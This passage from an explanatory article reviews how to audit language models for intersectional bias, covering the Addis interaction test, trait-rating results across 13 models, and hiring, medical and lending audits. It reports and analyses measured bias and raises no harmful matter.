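Shuffling also removes the separate effects, which causes the false alarms in the first row. Using sign-flipped data eliminates these false alarms, but the rule still measures the wrong distance. It does especially badly when a combination changes traits that neither of its two parts changes on its own. For planted interactions of this kind with a size of 0.4 standard deviations, the corrected rule detected none and Addis detected 53 percent.

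The 84 percent figure overstates how well Addis detects interactions, as Rahul and colleagues acknowledge, because the planted interactions copied a pattern that Addis had already found in real answers. When they planted interactions in five randomly chosen pairs, Addis found 95 percent of those with a size of one standard deviation, 52 percent of those with a size of 0.5, and only 2 percent of those with a size of 0.2.

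Addis is also weaker when an interaction affects the answers to only one question, because the other 81 answers dilute it. In that test, Addis found 53 percent of the planted interactions, while a separate regression for each question found at least 97 percent. But about half or more of the regressions' flags were false.

### What the search found in 13 models

Rahul and colleagues then applied both methods to 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters. They summarized the 82 answers as nine trait scores. The usual rule, compared with shuffled identities, flagged an average of 52 pairs per model, or 7.1 percent. Addis flagged 22, or 3.0 percent. Only about 9 pairs were on both lists, so the usual rule missed more than half of those Addis flagged.

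The 3.0 percent figure depends on how the answers are summarized. When Rahul and colleagues compared the individual answers instead of the trait scores, Addis flagged 7.5 percent of the pairs.

On the trait scores, gender identity with sexual orientation was the largest pairing of attributes in every model. Its 12 pairs of values made up less than 2 percent of those tested but a third of the flags. Addis flagged queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people in all 13 models, and queer men in 12. These three findings are related, because one strong interaction distorts the predictions for related pairs. After Rahul and colleagues added a term for queer transgender people to the regression, the result for queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models.

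The models typically rated queer transgender personas as more outgoing, agreeable and empathetic, and less anxious, than adding the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The differences were small. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, the typical model's rating was 0.28 points below this prediction.

### Caste and class

The search found little involving caste. No pair that included a caste stood out in more than 4 of the 13 models. But the personas were spread over 31 castes and communities, so each combination of caste and class had an average of about 54 personas, compared with about 833 for each combination of gender identity and sexual orientation.

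Rahul and colleagues therefore ran a counterfactual test. They wrote four versions of the same persona: a rich Brahmin, a rich Dalit, a poor working-class Brahmin and a poor working-class Dalit. (Brahmins traditionally rank highest in the caste system, and Dalits are the people it once treated as "untouchable".) The interaction is:

(poor Dalit − poor Brahmin) − (rich Dalit − rich Brahmin)

If changing Brahmin to Dalit raises a rating by 0.1 points for a rich persona and 0.5 points for a poor one, the interaction is 0.4 points. The four versions share the same scene and other attributes, so differences in those details can't distort the comparison.

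Rahul and colleagues used as a baseline the interaction between two small changes that they did not expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class. The interaction between caste and class was larger than this baseline in 12 of the 13 models and typically more than four times as large. The models tended to rate poor Dalits as more conscientious, less outgoing and less neurotic than would be expected from the separate effects of the two labels.

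An auditor who relied on the search alone would have concluded that caste hardly interacts with anything. The counterfactual test showed otherwise, but only because someone already suspected caste and class, so it can't replace a search for combinations that nobody has thought of.

### Rounding, wording and harm

Because models have to answer questionnaires in whole numbers, rounding can make two identities seem to interact when their effects only add. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2, and two identities each add 0.2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which still rounds to 2. Both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the answer changes only when both identities are present.

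In benchmark data with rounded answers, Addis raised a false alarm in 20 percent of datasets instead of the intended 5 percent. Including pairs in which rounding itself creates a detectable interaction raises the rate to 40 percent. The published alternatives that Rahul and colleagues tried raised false alarms in 73 to 100 percent of datasets.

The direction of an interaction also depended on the prompt's wording. In a check of 12 models with the original wording, 7 rated queer transgender personas as less anxious than predicted by adding the separate effects of gender identity and sexual orientation. That number fell to 5 with one new wording and 1 with another. The two attributes still interacted in most models, so the audit is better evidence of where effects don't add up than of whether a group is rated better or worse than predicted.

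Results for single pairs were not very reliable either. Only about half of the flagged pairs stood out again in the repeat audit with new personas. In all 13 models, the most influential scene changed the answers more than the most influential identity did.

Finally, rating someone as outgoing or anxious is not a decision about that person. Such ratings could lead to harm if an employer or a clinic used them, but the audit did not test any such use.

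### Is additive harm still harm?

A test for interactions can miss the people a model treats worst. In an invented example, a language model scores résumés from 0 to 100.

| Attributes | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, over 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Muslim, disabled | 80 | 80 | 80 | 77 | −3 |

A test like Addis could flag only disabled Muslims. An auditor who relied on it would address their 3-point shortfall but not the 20-point shortfall for older women.

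Rahul and colleagues defend the narrower test by citing Crenshaw's description of intersectional harm as more than a sum. Kanubala and Valera make a related legal argument in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*. They distinguish multiple discrimination, in which two biases add up, from intersectional discrimination, in which the two attributes cause harm only together. A victim of multiple discrimination can bring a complaint about each attribute, but a victim of intersectional discrimination may have no case on either one.

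Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions with known biases and tested several published measures of intersectional fairness on them, including Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted score. The measures reacted more strongly to additive bias than to pure interactions. Kanubala and Valera consider this a defect because the measures are supposed to detect intersectional discrimination. But reacting to additive bias is appropriate when an auditor wants to know who is worst off.

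Health researchers have had the same argument. *Understanding unequal ageing* argues that the absence of a statistical interaction does not disprove intersectionality. A working-class Black woman of 55 typically has worse health than a middle-class White man of 25, and additive effects explain most differences of this kind. *A quantitative approach to the intersectional study of mental health inequalities* adds that people in different groups may have different experiences even when a study finds no interaction. Rahul and colleagues also accept that a pair their test doesn't flag may still suffer harm.

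The two sides are asking different questions, and an audit can answer both. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* explains a method from health research that does so. The analyst first estimates the average result for every subgroup and measures how much these averages vary. The analyst then adds a term for each attribute and measures the variation that remains:

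additive share = (variation before − variation after) ÷ variation before

If the variation falls from 50 to 5, adding up the attributes' separate effects explains 90 percent of it. The first step shows which subgroups are worst off, and the second shows whether correcting the language model for each attribute separately would be enough. The method pulls the estimates for small subgroups toward what the rest of the statistical model predicts, so, like the lasso, it tends to hide an interaction in a tiny group.

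Asking whether a model is accurate enough for every group, as Himmelreich and colleagues propose, would also catch additive harm. But invented personas have no correct answers, so an auditor who uses them to test a language model would have to set a different standard, such as a maximum acceptable difference in scores.

### Hiring: a racial gap that nearly cancels out

The clearest example of a misleading single-attribute result comes from hiring. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100. Each résumé had work experience, education and skills drawn at random from real distributions, and a name that suggested a gender and a race.

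| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.452 |
| Black applicants compared with White applicants | −0.074 |
| Black women compared with White men | +0.379 |
| White women compared with White men | +0.223 |
| Black men compared with White men | −0.303 |

Black men scored 0.303 points below White men, but Black women scored 0.156 points above White women. These gaps nearly cancel out, so a report on race alone would have shown Black applicants only 0.074 points below White applicants, a difference that was not significant at the 5 percent level. An employer who responded to the overall gap by raising every Black applicant's score would have given extra points to Black women, who already had the highest scores.

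The effects of race and gender clearly did not add up. Starting from White men, addition predicts a difference for Black women of:

0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080

Their actual difference was +0.379, so the interaction was 0.459 points, about as large as the gap between women and men.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cutoff. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. New York's table would include these groups, but their impact ratios would not be alarming. If 35 percent of White men passed, the ratio for Black men would be 0.92, which is their pass rate of 33.6 percent divided by the highest group's rate, 36.7 percent for Black women.

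The researchers later extended the audit to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models favored women and that most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

### Do newer hiring models show the same pattern?

All of those models are now old, and hiring biases have changed between model generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models, using more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 percentage points in favor of White applicants in 2023 to 0.61 points in favor of Black applicants in 2024, and had disappeared by 2026.

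The 2026 result is encouraging, but the audit tested race and gender separately. An and colleagues' results show that a racial gap near zero can hide a penalty for Black men, so the 2026 audit could have missed one.

The two audits also disagree about GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that it favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while An and colleagues found that it favored women. Different résumés, prompts or versions of the model could explain this. In most other recent results, models favored women. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates, and suggested that developers' efforts to correct bias may be the cause.

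*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings for six groups defined by both race and gender with ratings for the same résumés without a name. For jobs in human resources, one Gemini model gave lower ratings only to Black men. The gap was large, at 1.3 standard deviations, but it was not significant after a Bonferroni correction. The models also often gave nearly the same score each time, so the standard deviations were unusually small and a modest difference in points looks large.

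Another Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower when it had a name from any of the six groups than when it had no name. Five of those six differences remained significant after the correction. This pattern suggests that part of the penalty came from the presence of a name, not from a particular race or gender. Across the audit, the direction of bias varied by model, résumé and group, so the results do not establish a general penalty for Black men.

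### Medicine: combinations without their parts

The best-known medical audit, by Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that nine language models made more than 1.7 million recommendations for 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to *Dr. Bias* (2025), the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, a hospital stay or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black and unhoused, or as Black and transgender.

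Those results show that the models treated some combinations of attributes differently, but not whether the combination had an effect beyond that of each attribute alone. The effect for Black unhoused patients might come entirely from the word "unhoused".

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 invented cases of digestive illness. Each case had one version with no social details and 33 versions with them. The models answered four questions about each version, for a total of 136,000 answers. The largest differences were in whether to refer the patient for a mental health assessment.

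| Patient | Odds of a mental health referral, compared with no social details | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.63 | 1.33–1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23–1.84 |
| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21–1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21–1.81 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18–1.77 |

If the models referred 20 percent of patients without social details, they would refer about 29 percent of Black unhoused patients (an odds ratio of 1.63) and about 27 percent of patients with low incomes (an odds ratio of 1.49). The confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The odds were also higher for unhoused patients of every race. A report on housing or income alone would therefore have revealed most of the problem, unlike the report on race in the hiring audit.

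The study can't rule out an interaction between attributes because it did not include every combination of them. Levartovsky and colleagues note that including them all might reveal further biases. It is also unclear whether an extra referral is harmful. It could help a patient under stress, or it could lead a doctor to treat a physical illness as a psychological one.

*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), an audit of emergency triage, is better designed for finding interactions. It starts from real emergency records and presents each case with all 12 combinations of two sexes and six racial categories. Because the symptoms stay the same across combinations, an auditor can compare the racial gap among women with the racial gap among men. Using real records also makes the cases somewhat more realistic than invented ones.

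### Lending: no evidence yet on combinations

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audited four open models on mortgage decisions, using real applications that American lenders had denied in 2023. Each application appeared once with a mostly minority neighborhood and once with a similar, mostly White one. With 8,373 pairs, four models and four versions of the instructions, this made:

8,373 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 267,936 evaluations

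The audit used real applications, so it could compare the models' reasons for denial with the lenders'. The reasons matched poorly, and often slightly worse in the minority version. A lender's reason doesn't prove what the right decision was, but it gives the auditor something to check the model against that an invented application lacks.

The audit varied only the racial makeup of the neighborhood, so it can't show whether the models treated, for example, older women in minority neighborhoods differently from older women elsewhere. The same method could test this if each application also appeared with different ages and sexes. Four combinations of age and sex would raise the number of evaluations to about 1.07 million, still fewer than in the medical audit of emergency cases.
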